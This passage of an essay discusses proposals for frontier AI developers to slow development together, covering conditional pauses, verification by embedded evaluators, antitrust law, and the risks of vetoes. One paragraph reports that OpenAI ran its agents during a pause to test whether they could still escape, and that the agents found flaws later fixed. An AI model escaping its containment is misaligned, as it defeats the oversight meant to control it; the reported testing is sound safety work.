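A company can also make a conditional promise purely for publicity if it expects the others never to join. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If that were his only reason, he could support a pause that included them. But he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, which suggests the disagreement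 is about more than competition.

The developers don't yet agree on what to limit. Amodei wants to limit how soon a new model can help build the next one, while OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could respect one limit and break the other. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman told his employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be hard.

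Developers would also have to check on each other. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace. But according to Zvi, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Rival governments have even more to hide, but they have agreed to inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

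Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centers, but they can't tell from outside whether a data center is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They would need records of what the chips were doing, and each government would worry that those records could reveal its military work.

### Permission to coordinate

American companies that agree to slow AI development might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could count as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

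Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC answered that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

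Whether companies need antitrust permission depends on what they want to discuss. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't think the company needed a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes current and former antitrust officials who also think existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. Federal guidance from 2014, for example, lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. But the guidance doesn't clearly cover agreements on how fast to develop models or when to release them, which a coordinated slowdown would require.

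The suspicion is reasonable, because companies have used agreements about standards to avoid improving their products. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, draws a comparison with European carmakers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could likewise agree on a safety standard and then stop trying to exceed it. Any permission should therefore cover agreements on a minimum standard but not promises to do no more than the minimum.

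Permission to reach an agreement also doesn't make companies keep it or bind those that stay out. A law that set the pace of development would bind all of them. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey a law without making a deal with each other.

### When it is too easy to say no

The curse also works in reverse, since one mistaken refusal can block a useful safety measure that needs everyone's approval. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record doesn't support their principle of conformity. The Seattle researchers who tested their flu samples for COVID-19 without permission are a good example of people who were right to act alone. But society could survive the mistakes of most people who acted alone in the past, and it may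 not survive a mistake with advanced AI.

Rules meant to slow AI down could also block safety work. During the September pause, OpenAI had to run its agents to find out whether they could still escape, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that the company then fixed. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security research for the same reason. But this exemption could become a loophole, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. An outside evaluator should check which projects a company counts as safety research.

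Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that the regulator would be the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects big companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

These are good arguments against giving anyone a veto over all AI development, but weaker ones against a veto over steps nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If a regulator wrongly refuses such a step, the developer loses time but can apply again with better evidence. A new safety test or software fix shouldn't need anyone else's approval, because one willing developer is enough to provide it.
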